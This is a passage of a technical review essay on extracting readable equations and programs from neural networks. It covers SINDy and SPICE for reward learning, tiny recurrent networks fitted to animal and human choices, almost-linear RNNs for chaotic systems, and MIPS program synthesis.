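The equation updates only the chosen option, so the constant −0.411 affects only that option, whereas according to the tutorial it applies equally to both and could be left out. The constant arises because the network starts both values at 0.5. A participant who starts at Q = 0.5 would start at 1.5 in the tripled units, so the network has to shift its scale by −1, which gives an expected constant of 0.3 × (−1) = −0.3. Deleting the constant without moving the starting values changes the predictions. For example, if a participant has chosen one option many times without reward and has never tried the other, the true probability of choosing the failing option again is 18%. The full fitted equation gives 14%, and the equation without its constant gives 38%.

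The fixed update in the larger SPICE network removes both ambiguities for V. Since V moves towards r itself, it has the same unit and zero point as the reward, and the network can estimate β separately. Nothing fixes the scale of the choice value C in this way. C stays between 0 and 1, but a network could still halve it and double its sensitivity.

The free scale also makes thresholding unreliable. In a network without a separate β, the coefficient on reward is the product αβ. Suppose two participants both have α = 0.3, but β is 3 for the first and 0.2 for the second. Their coefficients are then 0.9 and 0.06, so a cutoff of 0.1 would keep the reward term for the first and delete it for the second. The second participant would seem not to learn from rewards, even though the two differ only in how randomly they choose.

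Binary choices also give imprecise estimates of the underlying choice probability. If a participant picks an option with probability 0.7 on each of 200 trials, the observed share has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or about 0.03. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take 2,100 trials. Learning makes the probability harder to estimate because it changes after every trial, so the experimenter sees only one choice at each value. Combining the trials requires assuming that the same update rule holds throughout.

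The imprecision is greatest for strong preferences, when the participant almost always chooses the same option. The equations have to predict the logit, the logarithm of P(1)/P(2), which equals β(Q₁ − Q₂). With 200 choices at a fixed probability, the standard error of the logit is 0.14 if that probability is 50% and 0.32 if it is 95%.

Rewards of 0 and 1 also limit the library. For these values r² = r, so the columns for r and r² are identical, and SINDy cannot determine whether learning depends on the reward or on its square, however much data is available. Each option's update reduces to two curves, one for rewarded trials and one for unrewarded trials. Detecting a curved response to reward requires rewards of varying size.

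SINDy's fit does not reflect any of this uncertainty, since it may match the network's hidden states almost perfectly even if the network models the participant's behaviour incorrectly. To estimate the equation's uncertainty, an analyst has to resample the sessions, retrain the network and extract the equation again.

### Structural differences in depression

SPICE learns an embedding for each participant, a short list of numbers that the modules receive as additional input. SINDy then fits equations for each person, so both the terms and their coefficients can differ between people. *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations* (2025) reports that the method found new equations for human choices in a two-armed bandit task and that they outperformed existing models. Participants with depression had structurally different equations. One difference was a loss of nonlinear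 exploration dynamics, which regulate how flexibly a person behaves.

If this holds up, it is a more interesting finding than a lower average learning rate, since it would mean that a mechanism is missing. However, the presence of a term can be a matter of degree. Take a participant who learns at rate 0.8 from rewards and 0.2 from their absence. The update is

Q' = 0.8Q + 0.8r − 0.6rQ,

and the coefficient on rQ is minus the difference between the two rates. With equal rates, the term disappears. Two participants whose rates differ by 0.06 and 0.04 are nearly alike, but a cutoff of 0.05 would give them different structures.

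Noisier choices can cause the same thing. As long as choices are not close to certain, the information one choice carries about the learning rate grows with the square of β, so halving β means about four times as many trials are needed for the same precision. If people with depression choose more randomly in this task, terms may drop out of their equations more often even if they learn the same way as everyone else. One could test this by simulating participants who share one equation and differ only in β, running the whole procedure on them, and counting how often a term disappears.

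SPICE's tutorial on individual differences simulates 5,000 choices from each of two participants. One has a learning rate of 0.5 for all outcomes, and the other has a rate of 0.8 for some outcomes and 0.2 for others. The tutorial concludes that the method recovered both the difference in learning rates and a structural difference in forgetting. However, the code gives both participants the same forgetting rate, 0.2. The claim about forgetting may be left over from an earlier version of the example, but taken literally it describes a false positive.

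Real experiments yield much less data than these simulations, often only one session per participant. The tutorial recommends stronger regularisation in that case, partly to keep the learned dynamics in a form that the polynomial library can represent. The resulting equation is then simple partly because of the training procedure, so its simplicity is weaker evidence that people's learning is simple.

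### Networks with one to four units

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, assumed less about the mechanism and instead limited the size of the hidden state. They fitted GRUs, often with only one to four units, to the choices of individual animals and people. In the reversal learning task, one option is better until the reward probabilities swap without warning. In the two-stage task, each choice leads to one of two further states, usually the same one, and the reward depends on that state. A third animal task also swaps which state each choice usually leads to.

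| Task | Subjects | Network size with the best predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal learning | 2 monkeys | 2 units |
| Two-stage | 4 rats | 2 units (level with the best) |
| Two-stage with reversing transitions | 17 mice | 4 units |
| Three-armed reversal learning | 1,010 people | 5–20 units |
| Four-armed bandit with drifting rewards | 918 people | 5–20 units |
| Original two-stage | 1,961 people | 5–20 units |

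The networks were compared with more than 30 classical models. In each animal dataset, they predicted unseen choices better than every classical model with the same number of state variables. They also predicted choices better than ideal Bayesian observers, which make optimal use of the task's true structure, so the animals were not behaving optimally. On the human tasks, networks with two to four units again outperformed classical models with as many state variables. Ji-An and colleagues describe some of the improvements as numerically modest.

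These networks have few state variables but many parameters. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 parameters, while the classical models have 2 to 10. Their predictions can still be compared fairly because Ji-An and colleagues scored the models on trials they had not used for fitting. They also simulated classical models and fitted tiny networks to the simulated choices. The networks predicted these choices about as well as the model that had generated them, and the best network had the same number of state variables as that model.

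A network with a small state can be read without searching for a formula. With one unit, two options and rewards of 0 or 1, the logit describes the whole state, and only four inputs can occur. Plotting the change in logit against the current logit for each input gives four curves that together are the update rule. Different theories predict different curves. In classical reinforcement learning, unrewarded trials move the subject towards indifference, whereas a Bayesian observer in a reversal task treats a missing reward as evidence for the other option and moves towards it.

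The curves for one monkey looked much more like reinforcement learning. Unrewarded trials moved preferences towards indifference, and unexpected rewards caused large changes. But the curves also bent, so the learning rate depended on the current preference, and the two curves for unrewarded trials separated when preferences were extreme. Ji-An and colleagues interpret this separation as state-dependent perseveration. The separation needs more evidence than the rest of the curve because choices are least informative at extreme preferences. They followed up such features with targeted tests of each hypothesis.

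Their clearest new rule came from a two-unit network. After an unrewarded choice, the value of the chosen option moved towards the value of the other option, where standard models make it decay towards zero. One can write this as

Q_chosen' = Q_chosen + κ(Q_other − Q_chosen),

with κ as the speed of the drift. Ji-An and colleagues then added such a drift to an ordinary reinforcement-learning model. It predicted the monkey's choices better than models with decay to zero and nearly as well as the two-unit network. This is strong evidence for an extracted rule, because the rule survived on its own, outside the network that suggested it. The SPICE network described above could not have found it, because none of its modules receives the other option's value.

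In the two-stage task, the networks showed another pattern that the classical models lack. When a choice led to the less common state and was then rewarded, the animal moved towards indifference instead of towards a particular option. The effect was stronger in animals that performed better (correlation 0.62, p = 0.008). Those figures fit a sample of about 17 animals, for which the 95% interval would be roughly 0.2 to 0.85, so the strength of the relationship remains uncertain.

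For networks with more than two units, Ji-An and colleagues use a method they call dynamical regression, which approximates the change in preferences on each trial as a linear function of the current preferences. It resembles SINDy with a library of linear terms and no thresholding. For a person whose choices take 5 to 20 units to model, the method therefore gives an average linear summary instead of a complete rule. The human results also depend most on data from other people, because a tiny network needed between 500 and 3,000 trials per subject to beat the classical models, and the human participants had only 150 to 200.

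Knowledge distillation reduces the amount of data needed from each subject. Ji-An and colleagues train a large teacher network on all subjects, then train a small student network for each subject to match the teacher's choice probabilities. A target probability such as 0.7 is more informative than a single choice, which is either 0 or 1. For one representative mouse, the student outperformed the best classical model with 350 trials, while a network trained only on that mouse's data took 3,000. The disadvantage is that when a subject has little data, the teacher relies on patterns from other subjects, and the student learns to reproduce them. An equation extracted from the student may then describe the group more than the individual.

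Ji-An and colleagues also analysed a recurrent network trained to earn rewards in the two-stage task rather than fitted to behaviour. Earlier work had interpreted such networks as planners that use a learned model of the task. This network's curves looked more like those of a Bayesian observer with a single belief, but they didn't quite match, because the same logit could be followed by different changes depending on earlier inputs. A one-variable equation would therefore approximate this network well, but not exactly.

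### Routes without a network

In SPICE, the network mainly supplies values that nobody measured, but experimenters can sometimes measure such values. *Data Driven Equation Discovery Reveals Non-linear Reinforcement Learning in Humans* (LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues, 2025) applies sparse regression to reward estimates that people reported. These estimates have known units, which avoids the softmax rule's free scale. However, people may report their estimates inaccurately, and mice cannot report them at all. *Uncovering dynamical equations of stochastic decision models using data-driven SINDy algorithm* (Lenfesty, Bhattacharyya and Wong-Lin, 2024) similarly applies SINDy directly to simulated decision variables.

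The equation LaFollette and colleagues found is called the Quadratic Q-Weighted model. According to the preprint, prediction errors have a nonlinear effect in this model, with a bias towards negative errors. The published version reports that the model predicted behaviour better than traditional models on eight of nine published datasets. This is a better test than a good fit to the data that produced the equation, although readers cannot tell from the count how much better the predictions were.

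A squared prediction error can produce a negativity bias by itself. In the invented rule Q' = Q + 0.3δ − 0.1δ², where δ is the prediction error, a surprise of +1 raises the value by 0.2 and a surprise of −1 lowers it by 0.4. Separate learning rates for good and bad outcomes are the more familiar explanation for such a bias. With rewards of 0 and 1, the invented rule becomes

Q' = 0.7Q + 0.2r + 0.2rQ − 0.1Q².

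Separate learning rates also produce the first three kinds of term, and only the small Q² term distinguishes the two explanations. A cutoff just above 0.1 would delete that term. Experiments with rewards of many sizes can distinguish the two explanations much more easily.

Program search does without the function library. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (2025), Castro and colleagues let a large language model write candidate models as short programs. The search scores each program on how well it predicts choices and uses the better ones as starting points for new proposals. A program can contain a condition, a counter or a memory of the last switch, none of which a polynomial expresses well. A follow-up, *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026), starts from the observation that handcrafted models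 do not fully capture behaviour.

One weakness of program search is that the language model was trained on much of the psychological literature, so its proposals probably favour mechanisms that psychologists have already named. Programs that look entirely different can also make the same predictions, which is another form of the problem of non-unique coordinates. Because the programs are fitted to choices, their value scales are as arbitrary as those in SPICE.

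*Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) combines the two approaches. It finds trials that a readable model misses but that Centaur, a large model that predicts human choices well, gets right. A language model receives those trials and the readable model's code, then revises the code, and the cycle can repeat. In a case study, the revised models matched Centaur's predictions while remaining readable. Relying on Centaur keeps the search away from trials that nobody can predict, but the method also treats any pattern Centaur misses as noise.

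### Whether choice noise has structure

All these methods leave some choices unexplained, and the softmax rule treats these as random. The success of the tiny networks shows that classical models had counted some structure as noise. In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) looked for more such structure in 169,376 games by 1,392 participants. In each game, the participant is told which of two slot machines to play for four trials, then makes one or six free choices. People choose more variably on the first free trial when five more will follow, since trying the other machine may help them choose better later.

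The standard model, a logistic regression with three parameters, treats the additional variability as decision noise. If the variability had structure that the regression was too simple to capture, flexible networks should predict the long games almost as well as the short ones. Luo and colleagues tested seven network types, including GRUs and transformers. The table gives the share of first free choices that each approach predicted correctly on unseen games, averaged over the networks.

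| Training data | Regression, short games | Regression, long games | Networks, short games | Networks, long games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All participants pooled | 0.807 | 0.732 | 0.811 | 0.731 |
| Participants distinguished | 0.799 | 0.737 | 0.819 | 0.759 |
| First game only | 0.881 | 0.767 | 0.828 | 0.753 |

On the pooled data, the networks did no better than a three-parameter model. When given each player's identity, they were two points more accurate than individual regressions. This gain was about the same for short and long games, so the accuracy gap between the two stayed at six points. The gap narrowed in the first-game comparison, but only because the networks did much worse than the regression on short games and slightly worse on long ones. Luo and colleagues take the narrowing as a sign that the networks recovered some structure in long games. That test used about 140 games,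 so chance could explain the difference.

The networks' advantage looks larger when measured by McFadden's pseudo-R², which compares a model's average log-likelihood with that of a constant guess. It was 0.217 for the regression and between 0.312 and 0.385 for the networks. However, the regression's log-likelihood is poor for its accuracy. Always giving a 77% probability to the machine the regression favoured would have scored about as well as the regression itself. Much of the networks' improvement may therefore come from better-calibrated probabilities rather than from capturing new structure in the choices.

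These results only partly support the title's claim. They make it unlikely that the recorded choices and rewards contain a large hidden pattern that a better equation would explain. But as Luo and colleagues acknowledge, the extra variability could still have unrecorded causes, such as where participants were looking or how alert they were. The networks were also given little history, only four instructed trials per game in most tests, though a version that carried over information from earlier games did not close the gap.

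Randomness can also enter earlier, when a participant updates a value, and this affects the extracted equations more than noise at the moment of choice. The data include each choice, so the model can continue from the option the participant took, but they do not include random errors in the update, which are process noise. Suppose such an error makes option 1 seem better than its rewards justify, so the participant tends to choose it several times in a row. A deterministic network given only choices and rewards can predict this by learning that people repeat their choices. SINDy would then extract a perseveration term from a participant who has no such habit.

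## Chaotic time series: recurrent networks with few linear regions

The tiny networks fitted to human and animal choices were easy to interpret because the whole update rule of one or two units fits on a plot. Networks that reproduce chaotic systems usually have too many state variables for that. Piecewise-linear networks can still be interpreted because their update rule is linear within each region of state space, so linear algebra gives the fixed points, cycles and growth rates. The trained network is itself the interpretable model, so there is no need to fit separate equations that might not match it.

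Researchers were already analysing recurrent networks through their fixed points, the states that the update rule leaves unchanged. David Sussillo and Omri Barak's 2013 method for smooth networks searches numerically for states that barely change from one step to the next, then uses a linear approximation to describe the motion near each one. A stable fixed point attracts nearby states and can store a memory. A saddle attracts along some directions and repels along others, so it can move the state from one memory to another. Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, note that this analysis is local and leaves out how the state moves between neighbourhoods. In a piecewise-linear network, each linear formula is exact throughout its region, and the order in which the state visits the regions shows how it moves between them.

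### From one unit to the almost-linear network

Most of these networks use the ReLU function, max(0, z), which has a single bend at zero. One invented unit is enough to show how the analysis works:

z(t+1) = 0.5z(t) − 2·max(0, z(t)) + 1.

For z ≤ 0 the rule is 0.5z + 1, and for z > 0 it is −1.5z + 1. The formula for positive z has a fixed point at 0.4. Its slope is −1.5, so a small deviation from 0.4 grows by half and changes sign at every step, which makes the fixed point unstable. The formula for z ≤ 0 would have a fixed point at 2, which is outside the region where that formula applies. Such a point is called virtual, and the network does not rest there.

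The unit settles into a cycle instead. If it alternates between a negative value a and a positive value b, then b = 0.5a + 1 and a = −1.5b + 1, which gives a ≈ −0.29 and b ≈ 0.86. Two steps multiply a small deviation by 0.5 × (−1.5) = −0.75, so deviations shrink and the cycle is stable. Starting from 0.5, the unit passes through 0.25, 0.63, 0.06, 0.91, −0.36, 0.82 and −0.23. Writing 1 for a positive value and 0 for a negative one gives a symbolic description of this path, 11111010, after which 1 and 0 continue to alternate forever.

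With M units, the rule becomes

z(t+1) = A z(t) + W φ(z(t)) + h,

where A is a diagonal matrix, W a full matrix, h a vector of constants, and φ applies the ReLU. The signs of the ReLU units determine the region. In a region with sign pattern σ, the rule is F_σ z + h, where F_σ comes from A + W by dropping W's columns for the inactive units. The candidate fixed point is (I − F_σ)⁻¹h, and it counts only if it lies inside the region. To test a cycle's stability, one multiplies the matrices of the regions it visits, just as the example multiplied two slopes.

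Every additional ReLU unit can double the number of regions, so 20 of them allow more than a million. In *Tractable Dendritic RNNs for Reconstructing Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Brenner, Hess and colleagues (2022) reduced the number of state variables by giving the units more bends, but this doesn't limit the number of regions. In *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues (2024) limited the number of bends by applying the ReLU to only P of the M units and leaving the others linear, so there are at most 2^P regions. A network with 20 units and P = 3 has at most eight. Low-rank networks with random transitions, which matter when there is process noise, can also be piecewise linear.

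Brenner and colleagues report that almost-linear networks, trained only on time series, found the known minimal piecewise-linear forms of two standard chaotic systems, Lorenz and Rössler. They also prove that the sequence of linear regions that a trajectory visits preserves important topological properties of the dynamics. A region normally contains at most one fixed point, so a network needs at least two ReLU units to reproduce the Lorenz system's three fixed points and at least one to reproduce the Rössler system's two. In *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs*, Brenner and Koppe (2026) found that networks with few nonlinear units often match or beat fully nonlinear ones when data are scarce or a task requires discrete switching.

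### Training and judging a model of chaos

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. The average rate for the Lorenz system is about 0.9 per time unit, so an error of one millionth grows to about one after 15 time units. By then, even a perfect model will predict the wrong state if its starting state was slightly off. The same growth disrupts training, because gradient descent depends on how a small change in the weights affects later states. Over 100 time units, that effect grows by a factor of about 10³⁹.

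Sparse teacher forcing interrupts the growth. The network runs on its own predictions for a fixed number of steps, and then the training procedure overwrites the observed part of its state with the recorded data. Tamura and Tanaka do this at the start of each 200-step training segment and again after 128 steps. At test time the network runs freely.

Researchers then compare the long-run behaviour of the model and the real system instead of their point-by-point forecasts. To compare attractor geometry, they usually divide the observed space into boxes and record the share of time a long trajectory spends in each, p for the real system and q for the model. The state-space distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p ln(p/q) over all boxes. If the real system divides its time equally between two boxes and the model divides it 90 to 10, the distance is 0.51. Shuffling a trajectory's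 time steps would not change this distance, so researchers also compare power spectra, which show how much of the motion occurs at each frequency.

The state-space distance also has weaknesses. Tamura and Tanaka use 27,000 boxes but only 9,000 steps of the model's trajectory, so even a perfect model would miss some boxes that the real system visits. The distance is therefore more useful for ranking models than as an absolute score. They also discard any model states outside the range of the real data, which hides some of the worst errors.

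Short forecasts can fail to separate models that differ in their long-run behaviour. *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Brändle, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on Lorenz data. For five of them, forecasts stayed valid for 1.2 to 1.4 Lyapunov times (one Lyapunov time is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of e). Their long-run behaviour differed more, with state-space distances ranging from 0.17 to 0.57.

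A better statistical fit can make a model's long-run behaviour worse. In *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes*, Herz, Durstewitz and Koppe (2026) took 12 almost-linear networks that had learned the Lorenz system through teacher forcing and added process noise, measurement noise and random switching between regions. This gave each network a likelihood, the probability it assigns to the data. They then adjusted the weights to raise the likelihood of short windows of data. The likelihood of unseen windows also rose, but the models became too stable: their largest Lyapunov exponent, which had been nearly correct, fell far below its true value.

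The test may exaggerate the damage because Herz and colleagues fitted the models with noise but simulated them without it. Random disturbances can sustain motion that would otherwise die out, so a fitted model may depend on the noise that the simulation removed. They also found that teacher forcing can make the weights look more precisely determined than they are, because it follows one sequence of regions and ignores others that could explain the data. An overall measure of this precision was 10 to 1,000 times too high, although most individual combinations of weights did not show the effect.

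### Reducing a trained network by its fixed points

Networks with very few ReLU units may be able to represent a chaotic system but still be hard to train, so Tamura and Tanaka train a larger network first and then simplify it. Their method relies on a lower bound on the size of the network. A fixed point within a region must satisfy (I − F_σ)z = h, which has exactly one solution unless I − F_σ is singular. A network that reproduces Q separate fixed points, none of them on a boundary, therefore needs at least Q regions and at least log₂ Q ReLU units, rounded up.

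The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a parent network with 20 units, 10 of them ReLUs.
2. Run it freely, record which regions it visits and in what order, and mark those that contain a fixed point.
3. Make one ReLU unit linear. This merges regions that differ only in that unit's sign. Reject the change if it merges two marked regions, and otherwise continue with the remaining units until every permitted combination is on the list.
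4. Select combinations that leave the fewest regions.
5. Copy the parent's weights into a new network and retrain it while the selected units gradually become linear.

The search in step 3 takes little compute. With 10 ReLU units there are 1,024 combinations, of which a median of 476 passed the test, and checking them took about 0.2 seconds per parent.

Retraining is necessary because the fixed points do not determine all of the dynamics. In the one-unit example, the region of negative values contains no fixed point, so step 3 would allow the merger, and the rule would become −1.5z + 1 everywhere. This would keep the fixed point at 0.4 but destroy the cycle, and the state would grow without limit. Retraining couldn't repair this unit, since a linear rule in one variable has no stable two-step cycle. The single fixed point gives a lower bound of one region, but the cycle requires two.

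In step 5, each selected unit uses the activation (1 − a)·max(0, x) + ax, with a rising from 0 to 1 over the first 200 of 2,000 training epochs. The new network learns from the parent's free-running trajectory rather than from the original data. For the chaotic systems, its loss combines the error in the outputs, the error in the rest of the hidden state, and a penalty for the wrong sign in the remaining ReLU units. The penalty is ln(1 + exp(1 − sz)), where s is the sign of the parent's unit and z is the new network's value for that unit. If s is +1, the penalty is 0.31 for a value of 2 and 3.05 for a value of −2. During each 200-step segment, training resets the new network's state to the parent's once, after 128 steps.

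Tamura and Tanaka tested the method on noise-free simulations of four chaotic systems. The Chua systems have attractors with several spiral-shaped parts, or scrolls, and the Dadras system has an attractor with four wings. A run counted as a success if the network visited the specified number of regions and those regions contained the right number of fixed points. The success rates are averages over 30 parents, and a parent with no suitable combination counts as a failure.

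| System | Fixed points | Regions for success | Parents with a suitable combination | Success, direct training | Success, reduction | Fixed points in the right place after reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chua, 3 scrolls | 5 | 5 | 26 of 30 | 23% | 82% | 99% |
| Chua, 4 scrolls | 7 | 7 | 16 of 30 | 3% | 49% | 96% |
| Chua, 5 scrolls | 9 | 9 | 5 of 30 | 3% | 8% | 81% |
| Dadras | 5 | 6 | 8 of 30 | 0% | 15% | 22% |

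For four scrolls, most failures happened before retraining. Only 16 parents had a suitable combination, so the success rate could not have exceeded 53%, and it reached 49%. For five scrolls and for Dadras, about half of the possible successes were also lost in retraining.

For three scrolls, 126 of the 141 selected combinations kept three ReLU units, the theoretical minimum. For four and five scrolls, most combinations kept two more than the minimum. The minimum for four scrolls is also three, but 74 of 102 combinations kept five. For five scrolls, the minimum is four, but seven of ten kept six.

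The Dadras results show why an evaluation should check where fixed points lie as well as how many there are. The reduced networks placed only 22% of them correctly, and even large, directly trained networks levelled off at about 60%. A reduction that preserves the parent network's fixed points also preserves any that the parent misplaced.

The comparison with direct training may favour the reduced networks. When choosing which saved version of each reduced network to keep, Tamura and Tanaka penalised versions whose number of fixed points differed from the most common number among the parents. For the directly trained networks, they followed the parents' training protocol and selected on state-space distance alone. Success depends on the number of fixed points, so this difference in selection could account for some of the improvement.

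A control experiment gives better evidence for the method. From the same parents, Tamura and Tanaka made the same number of ReLU units linear but chose combinations outside the selected set. When they linearised the units gradually and trained only to match the parent's outputs, the selected combinations succeeded in 80% of runs for three scrolls and 71% for four, compared with 21% and 14% for the others. The choice of units therefore matters, and so does linearising them gradually. With the same loss, success rates averaged over parents were 74% and 38% for gradual linearisation but only 14% and 9% for abrupt switching.

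They also tested networks that store two or three bits. In this flip-flop task, a brief pulse of +1 or −1 sets a bit, which the network must hold until the next pulse. Reduction raised the success rate from 48% to 92% for two bits and from 29% to 78% for three. These networks all used their final weights, so the choice of saved version cannot explain the gain. However, success here required only a stable fixed point near each memory state and no other stable ones, not a minimal number of regions or correct saddles. The reduced networks recovered only 55% of the saddles for two bits and 41% for three, compared with 37% and 28% for their parents, although the parents generally made fewer errors on the task.

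Tamura and Tanaka estimate that a direct search takes 2.7 to 4.3 times as much compute to reach a first success as reduction does, counting the compute used to train the parent. The estimate covers the two memory tasks and the Chua systems with four and five scrolls.

### Continuous time

The networks described so far advance in equal steps, which is awkward for measurements taken at irregular times. Brändle and colleagues use the same piecewise-linear formula to compute the state's rate of change instead of the next state. Within a region, the solution is then a constant plus a sum of exponentials. A computer can evaluate this solution at any time without small numerical steps, but it must find when the state crosses into another region.

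If a single variable follows ż = −0.5z + 1 in the region z < 0 and starts at −2, then z(t) = 2 − 4e^(−t/2). It reaches zero at t = 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, and the next region's formula takes over. With many variables, the solution contains many exponentials, and the crossing time has no such closed expression. Brändle and colleagues wrote a root finder that locates the first crossing, because using a later one would put the trajectory on the wrong path. They also calculate how the crossing time changes with the weights, so that gradient descent can train the network.

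Cycles can be found in a similar way. In M dimensions, a cycle through r regions has M − 1 unknown starting coordinates on a boundary and r unknown travel times. The boundary crossings and the return to the starting point provide the same number of equations. An analyst has to guess the sequence of regions first, but the method can find unstable cycles, which no simulation would settle into.

The method is most useful for irregular data. In a simulation of a spiking neuron, the discrete and continuous networks performed about equally well on regularly spaced measurements, with state-space distances of 3.3 and 3.5. When Brändle and colleagues kept a random 10% of the measurements, the distance rose to 15.3 for the discrete network and 6.6 for the continuous one. The continuous network trained about three times as fast as a neural differential equation with a standard adaptive solver, but took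 about seven times as long as the discrete network.

A network with six ReLU units, fitted to voltage recordings from a real cortical neuron, had both a stable cycle, which corresponds to spiking, and a stable fixed point. It therefore predicts that the neuron can either keep firing or stay silent under the same conditions. Brändle and colleagues note that cortical neurons often behave this way. Checking whether a brief current pulse stops this neuron from firing would test the prediction directly.

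### A forecaster with two parameters

*A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz, 2026) simplifies DynaMix, a trained network that combines several almost-linear networks and has about 10,000 parameters. After training on 34 systems, DynaMix can continue a short recording of a new system without further training. Hemmer and colleagues replaced DynaMix's components one by one with simpler ones until the next state depended linearly on the present state z, the most similar recorded state c, and the state c⁺ that followed c in the recording.

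They then required the rule to work in the same way after any rotation, reflection or shift of the coordinates. Rotations and reflections reduce each matrix of weights to a single number, and shifts force the three numbers to add up to one. That leaves two free parameters. A further condition, that a state already in the recording must lead to its recorded successor, leaves only one:

z(t+1) = c⁺ + α(z(t) − c).

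Suppose the present value is 3.1 and the closest recorded value is 3.0, which was followed by 3.4. With α = 0, the forecast is 3.4, a copy of the recording. With α = 1, it is 3.5, which preserves the gap of 0.1. With α above 1, the gap grows until a different recorded state becomes the closest one. If the trajectory stays within bounds, this produces chaos.

The best α depends on the training objective. Hemmer and colleagues fitted the model to 54 chaotic test systems in two ways. Minimising the one-step forecast error gave α values below 1, which cannot produce chaos. Minimising the state-space distance gave a median α of about 1.01. The correlation between the models' largest Lyapunov exponents and the true ones was about 0.90 after state-space fitting and 0.18 after one-step fitting.

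The model, which they named DynaBase, was competitive with much larger ones, but counting only its two parameters understates its size because it also stores the recording. In the main comparison, the recording was 2,000 time steps long, and nearly every recorded state has its own linear region. The formula stretches all directions equally within a region, while the Lorenz system stretches some directions and strongly compresses others. DynaBase helps explain how a forecaster can work, but it is not a compact description of the system it forecasts. Hemmer and colleagues judged it mainly by its accuracy on the test systems, so its success does not show that DynaMix works the same way internally.

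### Matrices compared with equations

The three-scroll Chua system is a good case for comparing the two kinds of description. Its equations are

ẋ = 10(y − 0.05x − 0.6 sin x),  ẏ = x − y + z,  ż = −16y.

The system's equations have seven terms, one of them nonlinear. The reduced network has five linear regions but 440 weights, the same number as the original network, because making a unit linear removes a boundary between regions but no weights. The matrices of two neighbouring regions usually differ in only one column, which makes the network a little easier to interpret. However, 14 of the 20 units are linear and not part of the output, so their coordinates are as arbitrary as those of a linear state-space layer, and most individual weights have no fixed meaning.

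The readable result is a summary of the network. In the clearest cases, the five regions form a chain, each contains one fixed point, and the state moves only between neighbours. Finding this chain from the equations requires further calculations. The eigenvalues of each region's matrix, which do not depend on the choice of coordinates, give the local growth rates and frequencies. In successful models, three of the 20 eigenvalues closely match those of the real system, and most of the other 17 belong to directions that decay within a few steps.

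The equations are better for predicting what happens outside the data. Setting all three rates to zero gives 0.05x + 0.6 sin x = 0. On the attractor, the solutions are x = 0, ±3.43 and ±5.78, and four more lie outside it at about ±10.5 and ±11.3. The network was trained only on data from the attractor, so there is no reason to expect it to contain these four.

Sparse regression also works better when its function library contains the right terms. On the Lorenz system, whose terms are all polynomials, Brändle and colleagues measured a state-space distance of 0.17 for SINDy and 0.24 for the discrete piecewise-linear network. On the cortical recordings, where nobody knows the correct terms, SINDy's distance was 17.7 and the continuous network's was 4.0. Adding max(0, z) to the library would help only if the analyst already knew where the bend was, because the bend's position is a nonlinear parameter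 and the regression fits only linear ones. A piecewise-linear network learns the position during training.

The learned boundaries can reflect a feature of the real system or only the approximation. In the simulated spiking neuron, they lined up with the spikes, where the real system has a threshold. The sine in the Chua equations is smooth, so the boundaries in that network are a product of the approximation. A different network could have boundaries elsewhere and still reproduce the same attractor.

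## Algorithmic tasks: from recurrent network to short program

Simple algorithms have a few separate states, whereas chaotic systems vary continuously, so the linear pieces of the previous section usually only approximate them. For example, a recurrent network that adds two binary numbers needs to track little more than the carry, and after training its hidden states may sit at a few distinct points. An analyst can then list every transition in a table and look for a program that reproduces the table exactly. Michaud, Liao and colleagues automated this in *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024) with MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), which trains a recurrent network on a task and turns it into Python code without human inspection.

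### From weights to a table of transitions

MIPS first looks for the smallest network that can do the task. The update rule and the readout are small ReLU networks, and the search varies their widths and depths and the number of hidden variables. It trains five networks of each size it tries and accepts a size if one of them makes no mistakes on 65,536 test examples. Binary addition needed two hidden variables. Running parity (whether the number of ones so far is odd) needed one.

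MIPS next simplifies the hidden coordinates, which training leaves in an arbitrary form. It rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions, then puts the update matrix into Jordan normal form, which is as close to diagonal as a change of coordinates can make it. Two further transformations simplify the input weights and the constants, and MIPS then rounds any weight within 0.01 of an integer. For a network that sums the last five numbers, this turned five tangled equations, with constants such as 480 and −187, into a queue, where each variable passes its number to the next and the output is the sum of all five.

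MIPS then looks for one of two patterns in the hidden states. If the network stores b bits, the states form 2^b clusters. If it stores integers, they lie on a lattice, a regular grid that may be stretched or skewed:

h = Ak + c,

where k is a vector of integers, A a matrix and c a fixed offset. In one dimension, MIPS finds the grid from the greatest common divisor of the distances between points. Michaud and colleagues give the example of states at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. All the distances are multiples of 1.5, so the states are 1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 0.2, and the network has stored 1, 2, 4 and 5. With several hidden variables, MIPS applies the same idea to the areas or volumes of the cells that the points span.

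Once every hidden state has a label, the network becomes a finite state machine, a table that gives the next state for each state and input. MIPS fits a formula to each column of the table. For bits, it constructs several correct Boolean formulas and keeps the shortest. For integers, it tries a linear formula with rounded coefficients, then searches through all formulas of up to six symbols.

### Binary addition, step by step

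The adder reads two numbers one bit at a time, starting with the least significant. Michaud and colleagues plotted 10,000 of its hidden states, which formed four tight clusters, which two bits can encode. MIPS tries all 24 ways to assign the labels 00, 01, 10 and 11 to the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. In that labeling, one bit is the output and the other is the carry.

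Four states and four possible pairs of input bits give 16 transitions. The old output bit has no effect on the next state, and only the number of ones among the carry and the two inputs matters, so the table reduces to four rows.

| Ones among the carry and both inputs | Output bit | New carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

With b for the old carry and c and d for the inputs, the central lines of the printed program are

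next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b+c+d>1.

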